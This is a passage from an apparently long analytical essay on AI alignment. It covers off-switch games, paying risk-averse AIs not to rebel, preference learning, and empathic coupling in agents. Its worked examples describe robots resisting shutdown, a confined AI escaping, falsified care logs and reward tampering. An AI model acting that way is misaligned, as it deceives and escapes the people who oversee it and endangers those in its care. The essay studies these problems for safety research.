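LeCun has long rejected this line of argument. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate, and that intelligence does not itself produce that drive. They argued that the drive evolved in some social animals and that engineers have no need to build it into a machine.

That argument doesn't answer Byrnes, whose robot takes the key to avoid a flat battery, though it is a good answer to anyone who thinks a clever machine will be ambitious just because clever people often are. Turner and colleagues had this dispute in mind, and stress that the tendencies they prove come from the structure of the choices and not from human-like instinct. In the table, the only goal of the robot that slips away is to be in the library.

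LeCun and Russell argued about this on Facebook the same year. LeCun relied largely on safeguards that would let people recover if a machine behaved badly. So they disagreed partly about whether people could still correct a capable planner after it had found a reason to avoid correction.

### Short horizons and modest goals

An agent that looks only one step ahead has little reason to seek power. Turner and colleagues point out that if the agent cares only about the next state, and rewards are equally uncertain everywhere, it no longer tends to prefer having more options. In the example, slipping away leads first to a hallway, and a random reward is as likely to be higher for being in the hallway as for being switched off.

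But LeCun's planner also relies on its critic, and the critic of a robot whose battery has often run out will favour holding the key. A short horizon may well keep the robot from resisting a shutdown if it has neither experienced nor imagined one. The protection is therefore strongest for events the robot has never encountered and weakest for routine needs such as electricity.

Modest goals also reduce the danger. Gallow imagines a superintelligence whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would only delay the milk. But an agent with a modest goal can still gain by making success more certain. Suppose failing to deliver Vera's water costs 10, and the ordinary plan fails 2 per cent of the time because someone gets in the way. Locking the other residents in their rooms would cut failures to 0.1 per cent. The expected cost of failure would fall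 from 0.2 to 0.01, so the robot locks the doors if doing so costs less than 0.19. A small penalty for effort or delay is enough to stop it. If failure cost 1,000, locking the doors would save 19, and the same small penalty would no longer stop the robot.

### Paying a risk-averse agent

William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley propose making agents cautious about large gambles. In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), they recommend training AI systems to value wealth w approximately by

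$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w}$$

so that each extra dollar matters less than the last and no fortune is worth more than 1. People could then pay a machine with bad goals not to rebel. Suppose it expects a rebellion to succeed with probability p and bring it an enormous fortune, while failure brings nothing. It expects people to honour a promised payment x with probability q. Cooperation is better if q·u(x) is greater than p, which means

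$$x > -\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\left(1 - \frac{p}{q}\right)$$

With α = 0.01 per dollar, the smallest sufficient payments in whole dollars are these.

| Chance that rebellion succeeds | Chance that people pay | Payment needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | $394 |
| 50% | 99% | $71 |
| 90% | 99% | $240 |
| 99.5% | 99% | No payment is enough |

The first row is MacAskill and Thornley's own example. Spread over time, $394 comes to about 10 cents a day. An agent that valued every dollar equally would want nearly the whole universe at the same odds. Too much caution is also a problem, because a very risk-averse agent would prefer a 99 per cent chance of stealing $10 to a 51 per cent chance of earning $394.

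The last row shows the main limit. MacAskill and Thornley accept that payment fails once an agent is nearly certain of success, and they hope to use earlier, weaker systems to help align later ones. A reader of Forethought's newsletter worried that risk-averse machines would give no warning, since they would rebel only when nobody could stop them. The reply was that paying a machine to reveal its bad goals would provide the warning without the damage.

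Byrnes raises a more basic objection, that payments work only while people control what the agent can get. He imagines an AI running 100 copies of itself on servers around the world, each with its own income. To that AI, an offer of $500 would be just another business opportunity. Confining the AI would preserve the offer's value, but companies would lose the enormous profits they could make by letting it act freely.

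Byrnes sees a similar difficulty in asking a confined AI for advice on problems such as how to prevent the release of a dangerous rival. If people follow only plans they understand and like, the AI may do best by offering a pleasing plan that won't work. If they carry out any plan it suggests, it can escape at little risk to itself. One defender of the proposal replied that people should hand over control readily, because a risk-averse AI would then gain little by rebelling and would stop the rival in its own interest. Byrnes answered that people would be at the mercy of the AI they had just released.

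Risk aversion could still be valuable in systems that are capable but far from certain that a rebellion would succeed. Training would have to produce the intended attitude to risk, which MacAskill and Thornley think is likely enough to be worth trying because a broad range of attitudes would suffice. Even if this prevents rebellion, an agent paid not to rebel may remain as indifferent to Vera as before.

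### When cooperation pays

Laws and markets might lead an indifferent AI to treat people well without any special training. Shops and employers often treat people decently at least partly because cheating them would be bad for business. An AI that depended on customers, suppliers and courts would have similar reasons to behave well. Byrnes agrees that it would at first, but expects those reasons to weaken as such systems become more numerous and capable, until they no longer need people.

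An agent that treats kindness as a means is kind because it gets something in return. One that treats kindness as an end counts the other person's good among its own goals. A single choice can show the difference. Suppose the robot can save 3 by skipping Otto's night check. It skips the check if

$$g > dF + kH$$

where g is the saving, d the chance that someone finds out, F the penalty, H the harm to Otto and k the weight the robot gives to that harm. For a robot that is kind only as a means, k is zero. With a penalty of 20 and a 20 per cent chance of discovery, the right-hand side is 4, so it checks on him. If the chance falls to 10 per cent, the right-hand side is 2 and it doesn't. A robot that also counts 5 for the harm to Otto makes the check in both cases.

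The distinction therefore makes little practical difference where harm is easy to notice and bad for the agent. Vera complains and her family can change providers, so a merely self-interested robot will probably look after her well. Otto can't complain, so his safety depends on inspections. For a weak machine under close supervision, good inspections may be enough, and they are much easier to provide than a cost term that correctly represents suffering.

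Valuing kindness as an end does not always prevent harm either. If the robot counted the harm to Otto as only 0.5, it would still skip the check when the chance of discovery was 10 per cent, because 2.5 is less than 3. Byrnes notes that people have both kind and selfish drives, and sometimes the selfish ones win. He thinks this is also why treating machines well won't be enough. People who feel hunger, pain and curiosity can still make lovely colleagues, but he attributes this to the drives towards friendship and fairness that most of them also have. A person without those drives, he argues, may return kindness only for as long as it is useful.

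Another hope is that groups of sincerely kind machines would outcompete groups whose members keep betraying each other. Byrnes replies that someone would first have to build a kind machine. He also expects ruthless machines to be able to cooperate without kindness, for example by making enforceable contracts, inspecting each other's workings or running as copies of a single system. Those arrangements would protect the machines from one another but wouldn't have to include people.

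A capable planner can also change the numbers in the inequality. If the robot learns that the night nurse looks only at the log, it can record a check it never made, which reduces d almost to zero. A self-interested robot can then skip the visit to Otto. But the false entry doesn't reduce kH, so a robot that gives enough weight to the harm still has a reason to go.

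## Learning the cost from human judgments and behaviour

The robot can give Otto's suffering some weight only if its cost rises when he suffers. Byrnes imagined teaching a network to recognise suffering like his from people's ratings of camera recordings. Those ratings went wrong in cases like the drugged ward, which no camera had recorded. A planning agent can get around this because its world model can generate scenes that have never happened, so people can judge a plan before the agent carries it out.

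### Judging imagined futures

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, turned this idea into a method that they named ReQueST. They first train a world model on recordings of an agent acting at random. The computer then composes imagined sequences of events, a person labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and several networks learn to predict the labels. To choose a sequence τ to show the person, the computer maximises

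$$J(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau)$$

where p(τ) is the probability of the sequence under the world model and J estimates how informative the labels would be. A large λ keeps the sequences realistic, while a small one allows stranger and sometimes more useful ones. J comes in four versions. One favours sequences on which the networks disagree, and another favours sequences unlike any that the person has labelled. A version that seeks the lowest predicted reward shows people what the networks count as dangerous. The version that seeks the highest predicted reward brings over-optimisation into the open before the agent acts.

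In one experiment, the agent had to cross a square to reach a goal without entering a trap. It started beside the goal during training, but in the opposite corner, beside the trap, during testing. Software simulated the human raters. Methods that used ratings of only the agent's real behaviour in training got no information about the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. ReQueST used ratings of imagined positions all over the square. Its networks learned to recognise every unsafe position, and its agent never entered the trap.

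A search for the highest-scoring future could also turn up the drugged ward. People would see patients strapped to their beds and label the scene unsafe, and the networks would learn to score it lower. The next search might find a different horror, so people would have to repeat the process until the searches found no more. Even then, the agent might later search more widely than the computer did when composing questions, and find one it had missed.

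*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma and colleagues, 2022) tested ReQueST with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a simulated arena without falling off the edge. Twenty contractors spent a total of 160 hours exploring the arena to provide recordings for the world model. Contractors spent another 10 hours judging the imagined clips, drawing curves to show how good each moment was. The resulting planner ate two apples on average. A standard reinforcement learner, which learns by trial and error, ate all three, but only after falling off more than 900 times. ReQueST had 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than the standard learner, depending on the size of the arena, and all of those during training were contractors' mistakes.

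In a second arena, the standard learner's reward depended on the distance between two red blocks. The learner pushed the blocks apart, which kept its reward high without getting any apples. The contractors had drawn curves with low values when an agent went near the blocks, and only the agents trained on those curves did the task. Human judgment can therefore teach an agent to leave its own reward mechanism alone, at least when the tampering is as easy to see as contact with a red block. Rahtz and colleagues warn that future systems may tamper in ways that people can't recognise.

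They also had to write part of the reward by hand. The contractors' curves rose as the agent approached an apple, so the agent would have received the most reward by standing beside one forever. They fixed this by adding a bonus of 100 for making the apple disappear.

### Preferences with reasons

In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026) had a person generate sequences instead of searching for informative ones. In their car-racing game, ReQueST's search took more than three minutes to compose one 50-step clip. The person drove inside the world model for ten episodes of about 30 seconds, sometimes going onto the grass on purpose. The person then looked at pairs of short clips and said whether each was safe and, if both were, which was better. Answering 500 such questions took about 66 minutes.

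The reasons determine how strongly each answer counts. If the reward model gives the two clips total rewards R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, it predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_1-R_2)}}$$

Training moves this probability towards a label. If both clips were safe and the person just liked the first one better, the label is 0.75, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.75/0.25), or about 1.1. If only the second clip was unsafe, the label is 1. No finite gap gives a probability of 1, so training keeps widening the gap. The agent therefore learns that leaving the road is much worse than driving slowly.

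Over ten test drives, the agent trained this way spent almost no time on the grass, significantly less than agents trained on preferences without reasons. It slowed down for turns and scored significantly lower than one of those agents. A standard learner with access to the game's true score drove on the grass for about 50,000 steps while learning. The agent trained with reasons learned entirely inside the world model, although the recordings used to build that model included some deliberately unsafe driving.

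Changing the colour of either the grass or the road had little effect on the agent's performance, but changing both made it much worse. Kazantzidis and colleagues think the reward model had learned to reward grey and penalise green. The agent still worked when 60 per cent of the answers about two safe clips were wrong, but it failed when more than 15 per cent of the answers involving an unsafe clip were wrong.

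A second person answered the same questions. Among the questions both people answered, they disagreed on 2 per cent of those involving danger and 23 per cent of the others. The second person's agent also kept off the grass but drove closer to the edge, probably because that person had counted borderline clips as safe. People would probably disagree more about whether Vera's tense evening with her number plates went well.

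A harder version of the game added potholes and other cars, and the researchers gave each danger its own label. When they set the label for potholes at 1 and for grass at 0.95, the car drove onto the grass to avoid potholes. When they swapped the two labels, the car stayed on the road and hit more potholes. The labels define how different harms trade off, so they are an explicit but very short value specification.

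### Inferring goals from behaviour

People can also reveal what they want without answering any questions. Otto can't speak, but he can wheel himself to the lounge or the garden, and the robot can treat his choice as evidence. The usual assumption is that people choose noisily: they tend to pick what is better for them, and the more that is at stake, the more reliably they do so. If option a is worth U(a) to someone, the chance of choosing it is

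$$P(a) = \frac{e^{U(a)/\beta}}{\sum_b e^{U(b)/\beta}}$$

Here β measures how careless the person is. When β is close to zero, the person nearly always picks the best option, and when it is very large, the choice is almost random.

Suppose the robot considers two possibilities equally likely: the lounge is worth 2 more to Otto than the garden, or the garden is worth 1 more than the lounge. With β = 1, he would go to the lounge 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 27 per cent in the second. One afternoon he goes to the lounge. The probability that he prefers it rises to

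$$\frac{0.5\times 0.88}{0.5\times 0.88+0.5\times 0.27}\approx 0.77$$

After a second visit to the lounge it is 91 per cent, and after a third 97 per cent.

But Otto may be going to the lounge only because he thinks the garden door is locked. Unlike random slips, which average out over time, a mistaken belief leads him to the same choice every day, so each visit would make the robot more certain of the wrong conclusion about what he wants.

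### Helping while learning the goal

An assistance game builds this kind of inference into the agent's task. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) gives the principles behind it: the robot's only objective is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them. A person and an assistant act in the same world and receive the same reward. The reward depends on a goal θ that only the person knows, and the assistant chooses its actions to maximise the expected total

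$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{\,t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

where a<sup>H</sup> and a<sup>R</sup> are the actions of the person and the assistant, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Since the reward depends on the true goal and not on the person's approval, the assistant gains nothing by merely seeming helpful. It may gain a lot by watching or asking before it acts.

Most earlier studies used about ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built a game with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a video game in which players build with blocks, an assistant helps a person build a house from a blueprint that only the person can see. Each correct change to a block earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1. The assistant is a planner that searches through possible sequences of moves,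 using a network's predictions of the blueprint and the person's next action.

The table shows the results with a simulated person. The imitating assistant had learned to copy an expert human helper.

| Assistant | Person's building actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 245 | – |
| Imitates an expert | 241 | 3% |
| AssistanceZero | 179 | 26% |

Real players rated AssistanceZero 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human expert. AssistanceZero also learned from corrections. When it had built the walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the rest.

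To train the assistant, Laidlaw and colleagues needed a simulated person who behaved like a real one. They tested eight models against recordings of five people. The models that assumed nearly optimal choice, including one that allowed for noise in the choices, predicted people's actions poorly and built houses much faster than people do. The best simulated person combined imitation of the recordings with planning. Since the noisy-choice model predicted house-building poorly, it is unlikely to predict well how Otto spends his afternoons.

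The engineers also took every goal in the game from a collection of finished houses, so during training they could check each block against the true blueprint. A care robot would have no equivalent, because nobody has complete descriptions of what people want from their lives. The experiment is good evidence that an agent can work out which of an enormous number of well-defined goals a person has, but the engineers had already decided what form a goal could take.

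### Why an uncertain agent might accept being switched off

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same approach to study shutdown. A robot has a plan but doesn't know U, the plan's value to a person. It can go ahead without permission, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the plan and let the person decide. A perfectly rational person allows the plan only when U is at least 0, so letting her decide is worth the average of max(U, 0). That is never less than the value of going ahead or switching off, and it is more if the plan might be either good or bad. The robot accepts the off switch because it expects the person to press it only when the plan is bad.

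Suppose the robot is about to take Otto to the lounge and he has a button that stops it, leaving him free to go to the garden. The plan is worth 2 if he prefers the lounge and −1 if he prefers the garden. The table uses the probabilities from the earlier example. In the last column, Otto's use of the button is as noisy as his choice of where to go.

| Visits to the lounge so far | Chance that he prefers it | Ignore the button | Obey a perfect chooser | Obey Otto |
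|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 77% | 1.30 | 1.53 | 1.29 |
| 2 | 91% | 1.74 | 1.83 | 1.59 |
| 3 | 97% | 1.92 | 1.94 | 1.71 |

At first the robot does best by obeying the button, but after just one visit to the lounge, ignoring it is very slightly better. The robot now puts the chance that Otto will stop a good plan by mistake at 9 per cent and the chance that he will stop a bad one at 17 per cent. Stopping a good plan would lose 2 and stopping a bad one would save only 1, so the expected loss of 0.18 just exceeds the expected saving of 0.17. If Otto really did think that the garden door was locked, the robot is overruling him because of its own misunderstanding.

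Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the general pattern. If the robot's belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of letting the person decide is

$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'] - |\mu|\Pr(C)$$

where π′ measures how sharply the person's willingness to allow the plan rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. As the robot becomes certain, σ² shrinks to zero and only the negative term remains. Designers could keep the robot artificially uncertain, but it would then be less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

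Sometimes the robot should ignore the off switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) therefore requires only that an agent not try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances. Someone has to specify those circumstances and decide whether Otto is more like the toddler or like any other adult with a disability.

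A robot's confidence is most dangerous when its model is wrong. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in specifying the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. He prefers that obedience depend on one small component that engineers can verify. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, or might doubt that deferring to people would teach it their actual preferences.

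Even if Otto chooses perfectly, the robot may do better for him by ignoring the off button when it knows that the garden path is icy and he doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that private information like this sometimes leads an optimal agent to avoid shutdown, even when the people it helps are perfectly rational. Surprisingly, allowing a limited amount of communication can make the agent defer less. *Human Control* (2023) proves that an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should if several conditions hold, including that the agent knows everything the person has observed and that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed.

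According to *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), when people choose imperfectly, an agent will keep its off switch only if it is uncertain about their preferences. But uncertainty alone isn't enough. In the table, the robot that ignores Otto's button after one visit is still 23 per cent unsure.

### Goals and mistakes

The robot might avoid its error about Otto by learning what mistakes he makes as well as what he wants. Some methods already estimate particular biases, such as short-sightedness, together with a person's goals. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't separate a person's biases from their goals.

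They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what she wants, and a decision method p, which turns wants into actions. Her behaviour in every possible situation is p(R). An observer sees only her behaviour, and many different pairs of p and R produce the same behaviour. The table gives three accounts of Otto.

| Account | Value of lounge | Value of garden | How he chooses | Where he goes |
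|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Lounge |
| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Lounge |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Lounge |

The anti-rational Otto hates the lounge and always picks what he hates. Reversing both what he wants and how he decides leaves his behaviour unchanged. Even a complete record of what he would do in every situation would fit all three accounts. But a robot that accepted the anti-rational account would try to keep him out of the lounge, and one that accepted the indifferent account would see no reason to help him.

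Even if the robot preferred simple explanations, as scientists do, it would have little reason to reject the anti-rational account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an account's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing the signs twice adds almost nothing to the program, so the anti-rational account is about as simple as the rational one.

Another simple account holds that whatever a person does is exactly what she wants. This leaves no room for mistakes, while a realistic account has to describe them in detail. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic account would have to include that difference. A preference for simplicity therefore favours accounts that are wrong. The proof shows that the wrong accounts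 are simple, given a reasonable programming language. There is good evidence, but no proof, that every realistic account is much more complex.

### How small an assumption would be enough

Armstrong and Mindermann see their result as an instance of David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is". Even if what Otto wants is a fact about him, calling one of his choices a mistake means judging it by a standard that his behaviour doesn't supply. That standard has to be assumed, and getting from what he wants to what the robot should do requires a second assumption. Inference from behaviour therefore can't meet the strictest reading of the question, which excludes all normative input.

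Asking people for ratings doesn't avoid the problem, because giving a rating is also behaviour. Someone who sincerely thinks driving on grass is bad gives the same answers as someone who likes it and always answers backwards. ReQueST and its successor rely on the assumption that raters are sincere and mostly right, which is sensible but comes from the engineers rather than the ratings.

The assumption can be very small if the robot only has to choose between an account and its exact reverse. Suppose Otto snatches his hand away from a hot cup, and the engineers tell the robot that burns are bad for him. Then he must be choosing what he likes. If he uses the same decision method everywhere, that one yes-or-no fact is enough to rule out the anti-rational Otto, and the robot can conclude that he likes the lounge too.

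The account in which Otto never makes mistakes remains possible, and it is still wrong about the garden. The next assumption to try would be noisy choice. It can be stated in one line, but it treats his false belief about the door as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann think well of a method that starts from noisy choice and then adjusts the decision method to fit a person's systematic errors. Engineers could also add a rule that a choice based on a false belief is weak evidence of what someone wants. To use the rule, the robot would have to find out what Otto believes. In this case it could open the garden door and see where he goes. An agent in an assistance game has a reason to do this because it gains from learning his goal.

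A person's reasoning might also reveal her goals. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and stays in the hand. She may want to win the money or to flatter Bob by losing to him. If she is working out the odds from the cards, she probably wants to win. If she stays in because she infers from Bob's confidence that he has the better hand, she probably wants him to win. This works only if an observer knows which part of her reasoning represents the cards, and nobody can yet read a brain in that way.

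The remaining option is to learn the standard from people, who often agree about when others are being irrational. To agree, they must share some assumptions, which a machine could try to learn from their judgments. But those judgments vary between cultures, and even the order of questions can change the values people report. In one study, some participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument for the other side.

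No known short assumption is sufficient for every kind of mistake, but none of these proposals requires a complete theory of welfare. An agent could start with a few rules about mistakes and accept more as people notice its errors, which is compatible with the weakest reading of the question.

### Preferences, welfare and whose preferences count

Even if we knew exactly what people want, we might not know what is good for them. Otto may have stopped wanting to go to the garden because nobody took him there for years. He would still enjoy it, so on the felt-experience account his preference is a poor guide to his welfare. A defender of the preference account can reply that what matters is what Otto would want if he were well informed, but people's behaviour shows only what they want now.

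There are two good reasons to take preferences seriously. Vera usually knows better than a machine what suits her, so her choices are good evidence about her welfare on any account of it. Many of those choices are also hers to make, even when she chooses badly. But neither reason supports the first principle of assistance games, that the robot's only objective is to satisfy preferences. That principle makes one disputed account of welfare the machine's whole theory of the good, though it leaves the details to be learned.

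It could also give the machine a reason to change what people want. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an agent that is almost sure that a person's original wishes are the ones that count, but gives some small probability to the wishes she would have after being manipulated. Suppose that leaving Otto alone is worth 10 either way. Altering him so that he wants something very easy to provide is worth 100 if his new wishes count and 9 if they don't. If the robot puts the chance that they count at 2 per cent, altering him is worth

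$$0.02\times 100+0.98\times 9=10.8$$

and it goes ahead. Hibbard's machine had the same fault, and here it appears in an agent that learns from what people do. Some researchers would rather have the agent protect people's options, so that it can help them without inferring their goals.

An agent that serves more than one person must also compare how strongly each of them wants something, and their behaviour doesn't reveal this. The noisy-choice formula depends only on U/β, the value of an option divided by the person's carelessness. If Otto chooses the garden over the lounge 88 per cent of the time, the garden could be worth 2 more to him if β is 1, or 20 more if β is 10. If Vera chooses her window over the common room just as often, the agent can't tell which of them would lose more when it has time to help only one. It could assume that everyone is equally careless, or that everyone's best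 and worst outcomes are equally far apart, but either assumption is a judgment about how to treat people fairly.

Somebody must also decide whose preferences the cost should reflect. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest that the person in their game could represent the whole human race, but humans don't act on a single set of preferences. In a nursing home, the residents, the staff, the families and the company that pays for the robot want different things from it, and the company is the most likely to choose the raters. If the robot instead learned only from the residents' behaviour, it would learn nothing about what to do for a resident in a coma.

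## Making another's distress count as the agent's own cost

A parent can look after a newborn without inferring its goals from its choices. The baby's crying is unpleasant, which gives the parent a reason to find out what is wrong. Some researchers propose building agents in the same way, so that another's distress raises the agent's own cost. LeCun's hardwired empathy would be such a drive, and a frozen detector of joy and pain is one way to implement it. The experiments so far use tiny simulated worlds in which a single number represents the other's distress.

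### Observing a need and sharing it

Yoshida and Man (2024), in *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*, trained agents that have to keep their energy close to a set point, much as a body keeps its temperature steady. A quantity called the drive, D, measures how far the energy is from the set point. The agent's reward is the fall in the drive from one step to the next, times a constant β:

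$$r_{t+1} = \beta\,(D_t - D_{t+1})$$

Their first world imitates experiments in which capuchin monkeys on either side of a mesh shared food that only one of them could reach. One agent, the Possessor, has food and can eat it or pass it to the Partner, which can do nothing. Each agent's energy is either High or Low. High energy has a 10 per cent chance of dropping to Low at each step, and only food restores it. The episode ends if either agent stays Low for ten steps in a row.

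Some Possessors could observe the Partner's energy, which Yoshida and Man call cognitive empathy. Others had their own drive coupled to the Partner's, which they call affective empathy:

$$D = D_{\text{possessor}} + 0.5\,D_{\text{partner}}$$

| Observes the Partner | Coupled to the Partner | What the Possessor learned |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | To keep the food |
| Yes | No | To keep the food |
| No | Yes | To pass food often, needed or not |
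| Yes | Yes | To pass food more selectively, when the Partner was Low |

A weight of 0.5 on the Partner's drive is enough here to make a well-fed Possessor pass food to a hungry Partner. An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is High and 3.0 when it is Low. If the Possessor is High and the Partner is Low, eating gives a total of 0.05 + 0.5 × 3.0 = 1.55. Passing restores the Partner but leaves the Possessor with a 10 per cent risk of dropping to Low, for a lower expected total of 0.37. If both are Low, eating gives 1.55 and passing gives 3.02, so the Possessor feeds itself first.

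The other two worlds required longer sequences of actions. In one, the Possessor had to fetch food from the right end of a row of five positions and carry it to a Partner trapped at the left. In the other, both agents roamed a field, and at each step each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident that left it unable to move until the other brought food. Only coupled agents learned to help. On the field, uncoupled agents did not learn to rescue each other, even though either might be the next to need rescuing.

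### Reading the partner from outside

The 2024 agents received the Partner's true energy from the simulator. Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, also tested agents that had to infer it. Each agent displayed an "expression", a list of five numbers that a fixed network computed from its energy. The Possessor could see its own expression and energy, so it trained a decoder to estimate energy from expression. It then applied the decoder to the Partner's expression and used the estimated energy in the formula above.

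The table gives the average number of steps that both agents survived in the row of five positions. Where there are two figures, one is for a Possessor that observed the raw expression and the other is for a Possessor that observed the decoded energy.

| Decoder | Observing only | Coupled only | Observing and coupled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 356 or 342 | 2,147 | 2,625 or 2,812 |
| Untrained | 368 or 295 | 1,628 | 1,125 or 1,182 |

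A Partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps in this world, so the agents that only observed gave almost no help. Adding observation to coupling seems to have improved survival further, but the averages come from 20 runs, and their wide confidence intervals overlap.

In the bottom row, coupled agents kept their Partners alive far longer than uncoupled agents did, even though their decoder had random settings and so can't have learned what an expression means. Yoshida and Man hadn't expected this. They suspect it has to do with energy being continuous in this world, since it didn't happen in the simpler one. Whatever the cause, an agent can help a partner without reading its state correctly, so helpful behaviour in a test doesn't prove that the reading is accurate.

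The method also assumes that the two agents have the same network for producing expressions. A care robot has a battery and perhaps no face, and it could not learn what Vera's frown means from its own signals. Otto's face may have changed since his stroke, so that even other people misread him. Engineers would have to label human expressions, which would bring back the problems of Byrnes's detector.

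### A planner with the coupling exposed

Yoshida and Man's agents learned by trial and error and did no explicit planning. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, put the same idea into a planner small enough to inspect completely. It learns nothing. It simulates sequences of actions and scores each by the agent's own predicted internal state. The partner matters only through the agent's distress,

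$$d_{\text{coupled}} = d_{\text{self}} + \lambda\, d_{\text{other}}$$

where each d is a shortfall of energy from the set point and λ is the strength of the coupling.

In a one-step task, the agent has 0.55 units of energy, the partner has 0.20, and there is one item of food. The agent eats the food if λ is below about 0.91 and gives it to the partner if λ is higher. In a longer task, the agent has 18 steps in a corridor with food at one end and the partner at the other. A coupled agent fetched the food and delivered it to the partner at step 9. An uncoupled agent ate the food and idled while the partner's energy ran down.

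| Task | Coupled | Agent's final energy | Partner's final energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | No | 0.79 | 0.19 |
| One step | Yes | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Corridor | No | 0.745 | 0.02 |
| Corridor | Yes | 0.605 | 0.27 |

Sanyal then damaged selected parts of the agent. Cutting the coupling stopped the agent from helping in both tasks. Feeding a false reading of the partner's energy into an intact coupling did the same, so this form of concern depends completely on an accurate signal. It also depends on how much energy living and moving use. When they used little, a λ of 0.25 was enough for a rescue in the corridor. When they used more, no λ that Sanyal tried, up to 1, led to a rescue.

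The finding that observation alone has no effect is true almost by construction. Sanyal acknowledges that setting λ to zero removes the only way the partner could affect the score. Yoshida and Man's uncoupled agents likewise had no term for the Partner in their reward. A more informative result is that the coupled agents found the whole sequence of fetching, carrying and passing without a reward for any of those steps.

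Sanyal stresses that the score contains no separate term for the partner's welfare. But one of its four terms is the coupled distress, which counts against a plan with a weight of 0.4, so the partner's distress counts against the plan with a weight of 0.4λ. Coupling is therefore a social drive in the planner's intrinsic cost, wherever the code implements it.

Sanyal makes no claim about empathy or consciousness, and the results are not evidence that people help each other for this reason. They also leave out most of what makes a capable planner dangerous. The agents could change the partner's state only by feeding it. They could not drug it, alter its expression or stop looking at it, and one of those options might lower a planner's cost more easily than feeding the partner would.

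Homeostasis does offer one protection. The drive can't fall below zero, so the agent has no incentive to keep increasing the partner's pleasure once the partner reaches its set point. But it still has an incentive to make sure the reading stays there. It could therefore favor a drip for Vera over meals with her friends, because the drip would hold her blood sugar at its set point more reliably.

### Sympathy and approval in people

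Human concern for others is more complex than this, and Byrnes has spent years trying to work out how the brain produces it. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises his view that the brain has two interacting parts: a learning subsystem that acquires knowledge during life, and a mostly hardwired steering subsystem that supplies the goals and rewards that shape the learning. The steering subsystem plays roughly the same role as LeCun's intrinsic cost.

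*Social drives 1* (Byrnes, 2025) attributes much of human social life to one circuit in the hypothalamus and brainstem. The neuron groups involved are still hypothetical. The circuit's effect on someone depends on whether their brain classes the other person as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them.

| | The other person is thinking of something else | The other person is thinking about me |
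|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy Reward: their pleasure feels good and their suffering feels bad | Approval Reward: it feels good if they think well of me and bad if they don't |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude Reward: their suffering feels good | Provocation Reward: picking a fight feels good |

Byrnes would probably leave out the bottom row by fixing the machine's setting at "friend". His one reservation is that the circuit seems to work by briefly simulating the other person's feelings, and a machine that lacked an emotion altogether might simulate them badly.

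These rewards can come from thought alone. Byrnes points out that genes can build a detector for a large spider in view, but not for the belief that one is hiding under the bed. If only the sight were unpleasant, people would learn to close their eyes. He thinks a learned predictor feeds into the reward and extends the alarm from the sight to the belief. In the same way, news of a friend's illness hurts even when the friend is far away.

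Approval Reward comes to depend less on actual praise over time. A child enjoys an admired friend's praise, then enjoys imagining it, and eventually takes pride in being the kind of person the friend would praise. According to Byrnes, people get much of their honesty, their respect for others' wishes and their attachment to social norms this way.

To give a machine such drives, engineers would need it to have concepts of human emotions that they could identify from outside. They would then have to make sure it used those concepts when thinking about people, and connect the concepts to the reward. Byrnes considers giving the machine emotions of its own from which it could generalise to human ones, which is Yoshida and Man's decoder on a much larger scale. He leans towards letting it watch people and then searching its model for the right concepts. It could learn sympathy from videos, but approval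 requires live conversation, because nobody in a video is thinking about the machine.

### Why sympathy isn't enough

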